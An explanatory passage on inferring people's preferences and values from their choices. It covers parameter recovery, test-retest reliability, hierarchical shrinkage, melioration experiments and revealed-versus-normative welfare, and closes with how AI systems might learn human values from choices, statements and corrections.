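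In a second experiment, Bull and colleagues had 30 of their subjects choose between two decks. They measured sensitivity to the frequency and size of rewards and penalties, using four ratios for each, between 1:3 and 3:1. By the last block of trials, individual estimates ranged from −1.16 to 5.19. They couldn't calculate a slope for some people, who had stopped choosing one of the decks. Such a wide range of estimates probably reflects scarce data at least as much as differences between people, so Bull and colleagues averaged each person's estimates over the last two or three blocks.

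### Recovering known values

Before interpreting individual estimates, an analyst can check whether the experiment is able to measure them at all. This check is called parameter recovery:

1. Choose parameter values for a set of imaginary subjects, with about as much variation as real subjects show.
2. Simulate each subject's choices in the planned experiment, with the same number of trials.
3. Fit the model to the simulated choices, exactly as for real ones.
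4. Compare the estimates with the values that produced the choices.

Suppose true slopes vary between people with a standard deviation of 0.2, and each estimate has the standard error of 0.125 from the five-condition example. The true and estimated slopes will correlate at about 0.85. If the analyst draws the simulated slopes evenly from 0 to 2, the correlation rises to 0.98, although the estimates are no more precise. A recovery test with unrealistically varied subjects is therefore too easy to pass.

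Parameter recovery is especially useful for learning models, because their parameters can compensate for each other. In *Inferring reward prediction errors in patients with schizophrenia*, Li, Lai and colleagues (2014) used a model with a learning rate, which determines how far each outcome moves the estimated value of a deck, and a second parameter for how closely choices follow those values. They simulated 400 combinations of the two, 100 times each, to find which earned the most points. The best learning rate was about 0.35. Fitting the model to those simulated choices would have tested recovery.

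Successful parameter recovery shows only that the data would be sufficient to estimate the parameters if the subjects followed the model, as simulated subjects always do. If a real rat repeats its last choice out of habit, the fit may produce a precise learning rate that does not describe how the rat learns.

### Measuring the same person again

The next check is to fit the model to a second session and see whether people keep their positions relative to each other. Even if nobody changes, the correlation between sessions will be below 1, because each estimate contains error. Its expected value is

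τ²/(τ² + s²)

where τ is the standard deviation of true values between people and s is the standard error of each estimate. With the figures above it is 0.72. If the actual correlation were 0.4, the analyst could conclude that people had changed between sessions or that the model had missed something about them.

The formula also shows that a result can be well established for a group but of little use for ranking its members. Suppose everyone undermatches to nearly the same degree, with true slopes that average 0.8 and have a standard deviation of 0.05. An experiment with many subjects would clearly establish undermatching, but the correlation between subjects' estimated slopes in two sessions would be only 0.14, because most of the variation in the estimates would be error.

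Attitudes to risk have received a lot of this kind of testing. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, gave 1,507 adults 39 measures of risk taking and retested 109 of them after six months. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined data from 33 long-running panels with 579,114 respondents. They estimated reliability, the share of the variation between people that isn't random error:

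| Type of measure | Correlation after six months (Frey and colleagues) | Reliability (Bagaïni and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Choices in tasks, such as lotteries | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Self-rated willingness to take risks | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Reported risky activities, such as smoking | 0.65 | 0.60 |

In Frey and colleagues' study, people's descriptions of themselves were more stable than their choices, which is a difficulty for anyone who trusts choices over words. The low stability of choices doesn't seem to come from a lack of variation between people, since the tasks and the self-ratings separated people about equally well. Frey and colleagues suggest that people answer a general question about risk by recalling many episodes from their lives, whereas a task records their response to one set-up. A stable answer could also reflect a stable but mistaken self-image, though they cite research on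 impulsivity in which self-reports agreed with other people's reports much better than tasks did.

The averages cover measures that differ widely in reliability. In Bagaïni and colleagues' analysis, reliability for reported activities ranged from 0.18 for ethical risks to 0.91 for smoking, while for tasks it ranged only from 0.21 for insurance to 0.33 for investment. Measures with several items were considerably more reliable than those with one.

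Discount rates have been more stable across repeated tests than learning parameters. Kirby reported in 2009 that students' discount rates correlated at 0.77 after five weeks and 0.63 after 57 weeks. Schaaf and colleagues retested people on two common learning tasks after five weeks and found that the learning parameters were generally unreliable. Their simulations showed that the method could have detected high reliability, so they attributed much of the instability to the people themselves. They found that changes in mood explained part of it.

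### Measuring the same person another way

If a number describes how much someone dislikes risk, it should also hold in a different task. In Frey and colleagues' study, the behavioural measures correlated with each other at only 0.08 on average. When the researchers ranked everyone on each measure and averaged each person's ranks, the averages looked almost the same as they would have if the ranks had been random.

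Measurement error accounts for part of the low correlation between tasks. The usual correction divides the correlation by the geometric mean of the two reliabilities. For two tasks that each have a retest correlation of 0.46, this raises a correlation of 0.08 to 0.17, which is still very low. Frey and colleagues warn that the correction can inflate correlations badly when reliabilities are this low. Bagaïni and colleagues found a similar average correlation of 0.20 between behavioural measures, and differences in reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in correlations across all types of measure.

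*The risk elicitation puzzle* (Pedroni, Frey and colleagues, 2017) compared six behavioural methods in the same large project, so its results aren't independent evidence. The share of people classed as risk-seeking ranged from 0% in a balloon-pumping game to 79% in a card game. Only 13% of people fell on the same side of neutral in all six, compared with about 9% when the researchers shuffled people's results at random.

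Fitting prospect theory didn't reveal a more stable underlying preference. The median weight people gave to losses relative to gains was below 0.5 in the card game but 1.64 in a set of price lists. People's parameters from one method were almost unrelated to their parameters from another. The researchers compared decision models in three tasks, and the same model fitted best in all three for only 17% of people.

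Some of the disagreement may come from how tasks treat mistakes. Someone who chooses at random because the arithmetic is hard takes the risky option half the time. She looks cautious if most of the choices favour the risky option and reckless if most favour the safe one. Olschewski, Rieskamp and Hertwig (2023), in *The link between cognitive abilities and risk preference depends on measurement*, found no average correlation between cognitive ability and behavioural measures of risk taking, but large differences between methods, which they traced to the design of the choices.

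Results from similar tasks agree to some extent. Frey and colleagues found a factor common to several kinds of lottery choice, though it wasn't very stable over time. A general factor was among the most stable quantities in their study, with a correlation of 0.85 between measurements six months apart. But it came from self-ratings and reported activities, and it explained little or nothing about choices in the tasks.

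Learning parameters carry over only partly from one task to another. In 2022, Eckstein and colleagues fitted learning models to the choices of 291 people aged 8 to 30 in three tasks. A person's decision noise in one task helped to predict their decision noise in another, but there was no evidence that learning rates carried over. The best learning rate differs between tasks, so a person who adapts well might have a high rate in one task and a low rate in another.

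Bull and colleagues also compared their two card tasks. The 19 people who had learned to prefer good decks in the first task were more sensitive to the size of rewards and penalties in the second than the nine who hadn't, though no more sensitive to frequency. This is suggestive, but the p-values were 0.035 and 0.025 from four comparisons, so neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple tests.

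### Borrowing information from the group

When a person's data are scarce, the group's average slope may be closer to her true slope than the estimate from her own data. If true slopes vary between people with a standard deviation of 0.2, using the average for everyone gives a typical error of 0.2. Using each person's own estimate gives a typical error equal to its standard error, which could easily be larger than 0.2.

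Hierarchical estimation combines the two. The analyst assumes that individual parameters come from a group distribution, usually a bell curve, and estimates that distribution and the individual values together. In the simplest case, a person's estimate is

w × (own slope) + (1 − w) × (group average), with w = τ²/(τ² + s²)

The weight w is the same quantity as the expected retest correlation. The estimate moves further towards the group average when the person's own data are noisier, an effect known as shrinkage. With a group average of 0.8 and τ at 0.2, shrinkage has these effects:

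| Standard error of own slope | Weight on own slope | Estimate if own slope is 1.2 | Typical error after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.72 | 1.09 | 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.18 |

The gain is small when the data are good and large when they are poor. In the last row, shrinkage cuts the typical error by more than half. If everyone's data are equally precise, shrinkage doesn't change the ranking of individuals, because it moves all the estimates towards the average by the same proportion.

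Estimates improve on average across the group, but those for unusual individuals can get worse. Suppose a rat prefers the options that give less reward and has a true slope of −0.5. If its own slope has a standard error of 0.4, its hierarchical estimate will average 0.54, and the analyst would mistake it for an ordinary undermatcher. Vonder Haar and colleagues' data apparently contain many such rats, and fitting a single bell curve would pull all the estimates towards a centre that may describe few of the rats. A model with several types of subject could handle this better, but the analyst would have to decide how many types there are.

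Shrinkage can also create misleading patterns when an analyst uses the individual estimates in a further test. Li and colleagues fitted their learning model hierarchically to 24 healthy controls and 45 patients with schizophrenia, whom they divided by the severity of their delusions and hallucinations. The parameter for how closely choices followed the learned values had a group average of 2.91 in the patients with severe symptoms and 4.16 in the other patients. The evidence for a difference was weak, because the data were only about twice as likely if the groups differed as if they didn't.

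The researchers then correlated individual patients' estimates with their symptom scores, but the correlation of −0.26 was not statistically significant. If those estimates came from the same hierarchical fit, the method had already pulled the estimates for patients with severe symptoms towards the lower group average and those for the other patients towards the higher one. Part of the correlation would then come from grouping the patients by their symptoms. Using one group distribution for all the patients would remove this bias towards finding a link, but it would also shrink any real difference. A better option is to include the symptom score in the hierarchical model and estimate its effect directly.

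## From fitted preferences to what the agent values

Suppose a model predicts a man's choices well and gives the same estimates when a researcher tests him again a year later. He spends most evenings at the office, so the model assigns a high value to work. He may still wish he went home. Herrnstein and Prelec (1991) argue in *Melioration* that choices spread over many occasions, such as how much to exercise, save or gamble, can be predictably poor by the person's own preferences. If they are right, a good and stable fit doesn't establish that he values the extra work or that he is better off for doing it.

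### A machine that rewarded patience

Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues (1993), in *Utility Maximization and Melioration*, built a computer game to study choices of this kind. In one version, 24 people pressed either of two buttons on a "money machine". Each press dropped a one-cent coin, and the player had to wait for the coin to land before pressing again. If r is the share of right-hand presses among the last ten, the waits in seconds were

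right: 4r + 2

left: 4r + 4

The right-hand coin always fell two seconds sooner than the left-hand one. But each right-hand press also added 0.4 seconds to each of the next ten waits, whichever button the player pressed, so saving two seconds added four seconds to later waits. Over 900 seconds, a player who always pressed right would earn about 150 coins, and one who always pressed left would earn about 225.

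In the second half of the session, the average player pressed right almost 80% of the time. This is melioration, because the players favoured the option with the better current return. Herrnstein and colleagues call the neglected effect on later payoffs an "internality", by analogy with the externalities that one person's actions impose on others.

Another 20 people played a version in which the coins differed in value instead of speed. The right-hand coin was always worth 0.3 cents more, but pressing right reduced the value of both coins for the next ten presses. These players pressed right only about 30% of the time. An analyst with data from just one version would have concluded either that people ignore the future or that they mostly take it into account.

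Herrnstein and colleagues then returned to the version with waits and gave some players a hint. Each group had 12 people. The medium hint warned that repeated choices might speed up or slow down the payoffs. The strong hint identified the button that sped up both payoffs and the one that slowed them down. The coin totals below are calculated for someone who kept to the group's average share:

| Hint | Presses of the quicker button, last third of the session | Coins in 900 seconds at that share | Players close to the best strategy |
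|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 157 | 0 |
| Medium | 73% | 165 | 1 |
| Strong | 40% | 188 | 3 |

The hints helped, but most players who received the strong hint still fell well short of the best strategy. Practice didn't help the medium-hint group, who pressed the quicker button 58% of the time in the first two thirds of the session and 73% in the last third.

### A mistake or a preference for the present

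The players may have misunderstood the payoffs. They did better when the machine displayed the rewards as numbers, when they had a hint about how their choices mattered, and when the waits depended on the last three presses instead of the last ten. Nobody in the group without a hint could state the best rule afterwards, and many of the players who lost the most said they had picked the shorter wait each time. On this reading, they wanted the money, but their choices did not reflect that.

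Alternatively, they may have cared more about getting the next coin quickly. For that to justify pressing right, a player would have to give each wait at least 13% less weight than the one before. At six seconds a coin, a wait one minute away would then count for only a quarter as much as a wait now. People who sat through a session of up to an hour for roughly $10 seem unlikely to discount the future that steeply, so ordinary impatience probably isn't the whole explanation.

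A narrower explanation based on temptation is more plausible, in which a player knows better but can't resist the quick coin. Herrnstein and colleagues tested this by having 64 people play once to earn coins and once to avoid losing them. When each coin was a loss, impatiently pressing the quicker button helped, because it slowed the losses in the long run. Players did slightly better in this version, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

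Several players who had received hints broke a sensible rule on more than a quarter of their late choices, then described that same rule afterwards. That could be weakness of will, but some players who ignored the hint said they hadn't believed it. The four researchers disagreed about which interpretation the experiment with hints supported.

Sims, Neth and colleagues (2013), in *Melioration as Rational Choice*, offer a further interpretation, that players may choose sensibly given what they have had a chance to learn. They had 12 students make 800 choices between two buttons that paid 2 cents or nothing. If a student had pressed the better long-term button n times in the last ten choices, the chances of a payment were

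better long-term button: (2/3)(n/10)

other button: 1/3 + (2/3)(n/10)

Always pressing the button that paid more in the long run would have earned $10.67 on average, twice as much as always pressing the other. The students earned an average of $7.72. Seven clearly favoured the button with the lower total, and three favoured the better one.

Sims and colleagues then calculated what an ideal learner would have believed after seeing the same results. Like the students, this learner didn't know how many past choices mattered or in what way. Ten choices can form 1,024 sequences, but the learner has to discover that only the 11 possible values of n affect the payoffs. After 400 choices, it would have concluded for about half the students that always pressing the better button was the worst strategy. If the choices had been made at random, it would have needed more than 20,000 trials, or almost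 24 hours in the laboratory, to discover which button was better.

Pressing the better button more often would not have solved the problem, because occasional presses of the other button would then almost always have paid. Feedback about the total may not solve it either, because it can show that a better strategy exists without showing what it is. Neth, Sims and Gray, in *Melioration Dominates Maximization*, regularly told players how much they could have earned, and 19 of 22 still favoured the worse button.

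This is a good reply to anyone who calls the students irrational because they earned less than they could have. It is less convincing for the 1993 players who got the strong hint, because the experimenters had told them which button helped. Sims and colleagues also acknowledge that people might learn faster than their model, for example by guessing early that only the number of presses matters.

Even if the students chose rationally, they left with less money than they could have had. A person can therefore respond sensibly to the evidence and still do badly by her own standards. An analyst needs to know what the person believed about the payoffs to infer what she values, and also needs to know whether those beliefs were true to judge whether she is better off.

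### Choice as the standard of welfare

Many economists would still judge people's welfare by their choices. *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice* (Edelman, 2021) argues for replacing this approach but describes its advantages fairly. Choices are detailed, cover every part of life, and show the trade-offs people actually make. People who can't easily explain what they want can still choose. Relying on choices also avoids paternalism, because nobody else has to decide what is good for the person choosing.

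There are two ways to defend the approach. The first is to say that choices reveal a person's true objectives, which faces all the problems of separating a reward from a planner. The second, which Bernheim and Rangel (2008) prefer in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, is to define welfare by choice itself, which doesn't require knowing why the person chose as she did. Bernheim argues elsewhere that attempts to measure well-being directly also run into serious conceptual difficulties.

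Defining welfare by choice becomes difficult when a person's choices conflict. In American workplace retirement plans where employees could join by ticking a box, about 50% had joined after a year. The figure was about 70% when the employer required them to make a choice, and 90% when the employer enrolled everyone who didn't opt out. The enrolment method affected participation even though it didn't change what the plan offered.

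Bernheim and Rangel use the term "ancillary conditions" for features of a choice situation that may affect the choice but that the analyst doesn't count as part of the options. Their rule is that x is better than y for a person if she never chooses y when x is available, whatever the ancillary conditions. The rule leaves x and y unranked if she sometimes chooses each when both are available, and it never produces a cycle.

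Suppose the employees under the three arrangements were alike, and that anyone who joins under one would also join under those with higher participation. Then 50% would always join and 10% never would. For the remaining 40%, the rule doesn't determine whether joining is better.

An analyst can reduce this ambiguity by discarding some choices, such as those made in situations that confuse or manipulate people. If only the choices people were required to make count, joining is better for 70% and worse for 30%. But the analyst has to justify discarding the others. Suppose a woman decides on Monday to have fruit on Friday, but on Friday she takes cake. Monday's choice may be the better guide because temptation didn't affect it, or Friday's may be because she couldn't properly appreciate the cake until then. Bernheim and Rangel accept that her choices can't settle this.

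Their rule is a cautious way to handle conflicting choices, and it shows exactly where an analyst has added a judgement. It is less useful when someone makes the same mistake under every condition. Her choices then never conflict, so an analyst following the rule will count the mistake as her preference unless there is some other reason to discard those choices.

### When to doubt a choice

Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How Are Preferences Revealed?*, distinguish revealed preferences from normative preferences, which represent a person's actual interests. Beshears and colleagues say that economists nearly always assume the two are the same. They list five conditions that make a gap more likely:

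- passive choice, such as staying with a default
- complexity
- limited personal experience
- marketing by third parties
- choices whose costs and benefits fall at different times

The game from 1993 met at least three of these conditions. Its payoffs were complex, the players were new to it, and each press affected later waits. An analyst using the list would therefore have had reason not to read the players' choices as their interests. The list wouldn't have shown how large the gap between the two was, or that it was smaller when the coins differed in value.

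Beshears and colleagues discuss six approaches to finding normative preferences, and the 1993 results suggest how well several of them might work. One is to look at the choices people settle on after long experience. In the medium-hint group, experience made the choices worse, although the 15-minute session was short. Another is to combine many people's choices, so that errors that differ from person to person should cancel out. But most players without a hint made the same error, so their average was close to the worst strategy.

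Giving people better information worked best in the game, since the strong hint cut presses of the quicker button from 86% to 40%. Researchers could also ask people what they prefer or require them to make an active decision, though requiring a decision would not have helped these players, who already made one with every press. The remaining approach, structural estimation, fits preferences and biases together.

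### Values that don't fit on one scale

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences represent human values poorly, and that utility functions represent them even less well. People choose for reasons, for example because an option seems kind or fair, and they build their preferences from those reasons. A utility function keeps the resulting ranking but leaves out the reasons.

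The reasons behind a choice matter when circumstances change. Suppose two people each give 10% of their income to charity, one out of concern for the poor and the other to impress the neighbours. A model of their past giving could assign them the same parameters. If all donations became anonymous, only the first would have a reason to continue.

A utility function also assumes that a person can compare everything she values on a single scale. If a woman is equally likely to choose a career in law or one in music whenever a researcher asks, a logit model gives them the same utility. An extra $5,000 a year in law should then make her more likely to choose it. If she is still equally likely to choose either, the model can fit her choices only by giving the money no value. Yet she would always take the better-paid of two otherwise identical jobs in law. She may have no common measure for what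 law and music offer her.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point to alternatives, such as giving each option a range of utilities instead of one number. An analyst could then leave options unranked when their ranges overlap. Bernheim and Rangel's rule also allows unranked options, so this objection applies more to utility functions than to using choices as evidence. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept learning a reward function for narrow tasks in which people are willing to put their values on one scale.

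### Scrolling and dangerous work

Social media companies have enormous records of what people click, watch and share. Edelman describes these engagement metrics as revealed preferences added together. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan modelled why these metrics can mislead even a company that cares only about its users' happiness. In the model, a user has an impulsive side and a more considered side, which can disagree about whether to keep scrolling, but the company sees only how long she stays.

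Suppose the first ten minutes of a visit are worth 10 to a user, later minutes are worth nothing, and every minute of her time counts as a loss of 0.5. If she leaves after ten minutes, her net benefit is 5. If the company makes the feed harder to leave and she stays for 18 minutes, engagement rises by 80% but her net benefit falls to 1. At 22 minutes she loses 1 on every visit, and on reflection she may delete the app. Kleinberg and colleagues' model produces this pattern of rising engagement followed by a sudden departure. In other cases, content that increases engagement also makes users happier, so engagement alone can't show which is happening.

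Milli and colleagues (2025) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a feed that put the newest posts first. The ranking algorithm amplified angry political posts and posts hostile to the other side. Users said these posts made them feel worse about their political opponents, and they didn't prefer the political posts the algorithm selected. This is fairly direct evidence of a gap between engagement and stated wishes, though it comes from one platform. Ranking posts by what users said they wanted reduced the hostility but may also have strengthened echo chambers.

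Economists face a similar problem when they use wages to estimate how much people value their lives. Suppose workers accept an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each year for an extra $1,000 in annual pay. Dividing the pay by the risk gives $10 million per life. Governments need a figure like this to decide, for example, whether a lower speed limit is worth the delay.

*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons to doubt such estimates. Dangerous jobs differ from safe ones in ways the data don't record. If $400 of the extra pay compensates for night shifts, only the other $600 compensates for risk, and the estimate falls to $6 million. People are also poor at judging small changes in risk. If these workers also believe the extra risk is 1 in 5,000, twice the actual figure, the estimate falls to $3 million.

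The people who take dangerous jobs may also have unusual preferences, so even a correct estimate for them might not apply to everyone else. Someone may believe that life is priceless and still not wear a seat belt. Abdel Haq and colleagues conclude that what people do isn't automatically better evidence than what they say.

### Further evidence for AI systems

AI developers face these problems when they train a system to learn goals from people's behaviour. They may use inverse reinforcement learning, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a system's outputs and the developers fit a reward function to those people's choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain that both methods usually assume people maximize a reward, with some random error. A system that made this assumption about the players in 1993 would infer that they liked the right-hand button and would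 press it for them.

One remedy is to ask people what they want. Abdel Haq and colleagues asked Americans to read pairs of life stories and choose the life they would prefer for themselves. The stories varied in features such as income, age at death and hardship at work, so nobody had to judge a small probability. The analysis covered 29,748 choices by 2,907 people. Two people who read the same pair agreed only 61% of the time.

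The researchers also gave the stories to GPT-5.4, an OpenAI language model. Its choices correlated with a person's choices at 0.33, compared with 0.22 between two people. Its valuations of longer life and of hardship at work were within 50% of those estimated from people. This suggests that a model can learn something about common preferences from text. But Abdel Haq and colleagues say they can't establish whether it can reveal a particular individual's preferences, and an assistant that relied on its guesses might serve an average person instead of its user.

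Stated preferences have their own faults. People may say that relationships matter more to them than income and then take the better-paid job over the more fulfilling one. They might have given a flattering answer or failed to live by a sincere one, and asking them again wouldn't necessarily show which.

Corrections provide another kind of evidence. In some robotics research, a person pushes a robot's arm when it moves in the wrong way, and the robot uses the push to revise its estimate of what she wants. In 2017, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that a machine that is uncertain about its goal can have a reason to let a person switch it off, because it can learn something about that goal from her decision. This reason is weaker if she often makes mistakes.

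People can also correct only what they notice and understand. A player in 1993 who believed the quicker button was better might have corrected a machine that pressed the slower one. The machine would then have learned the player's mistake from the correction as well as from the original choices. The machine also can't safely treat a lack of correction as approval, since the person may not have been paying attention.

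Edelman proposes helping people reflect on their choices by asking what they look for when they form their options, because this may reveal more than the option they choose. He imagines a woman, Janet, who takes a miserable job to feed her children. An interviewer would ask which alternatives she had considered. If she had been looking for many ways to take responsibility for her family, the choice may reflect one of her values. If she had been desperate for any job that paid, it reflects her situation more than her values.

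The interviewer would also ask whether Janet would happily let a clone take over the task. Someone who watches the road only to avoid a crash would probably be glad to hand it over, but someone who values being honest with friends would want to do it herself. Edelman admits that such interviews require more introspection and eloquence than ordinary choices and that the answers are much harder to verify. Reflection may also change what a person wants. If people construct their preferences from reasons, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues believe, an interviewer who suggests new reasons may help create the preference the interview was supposed to find.

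A system can combine all these kinds of evidence. In 2020, Jeon, Milli and Dragan proposed treating demonstrations, corrections, comparisons and even the use of an off switch as choices from different sets of options. The system can then learn from all of them with one method, though the method still needs an assumption about how people choose in each case. Combining sources helps most when they are likely to go wrong in different ways. If a user spends hours on a feed, says she enjoys it and still wants it after thinking it over, that is much stronger evidence that she values it than the hours alone. If she says she wants to stop, more data on her scrolling won't resolve the conflict between what she says and what she does.

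Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would change the aim as well as the evidence. They propose that an AI assistant should follow the standards of a good assistant, as negotiated by the people it affects. Such an assistant wouldn't fill a man's evenings with meetings just because he usually works late. The proposal relies less on inferred preferences, but people may disagree about what a good assistant should do, such as whether it should remind him to go home.
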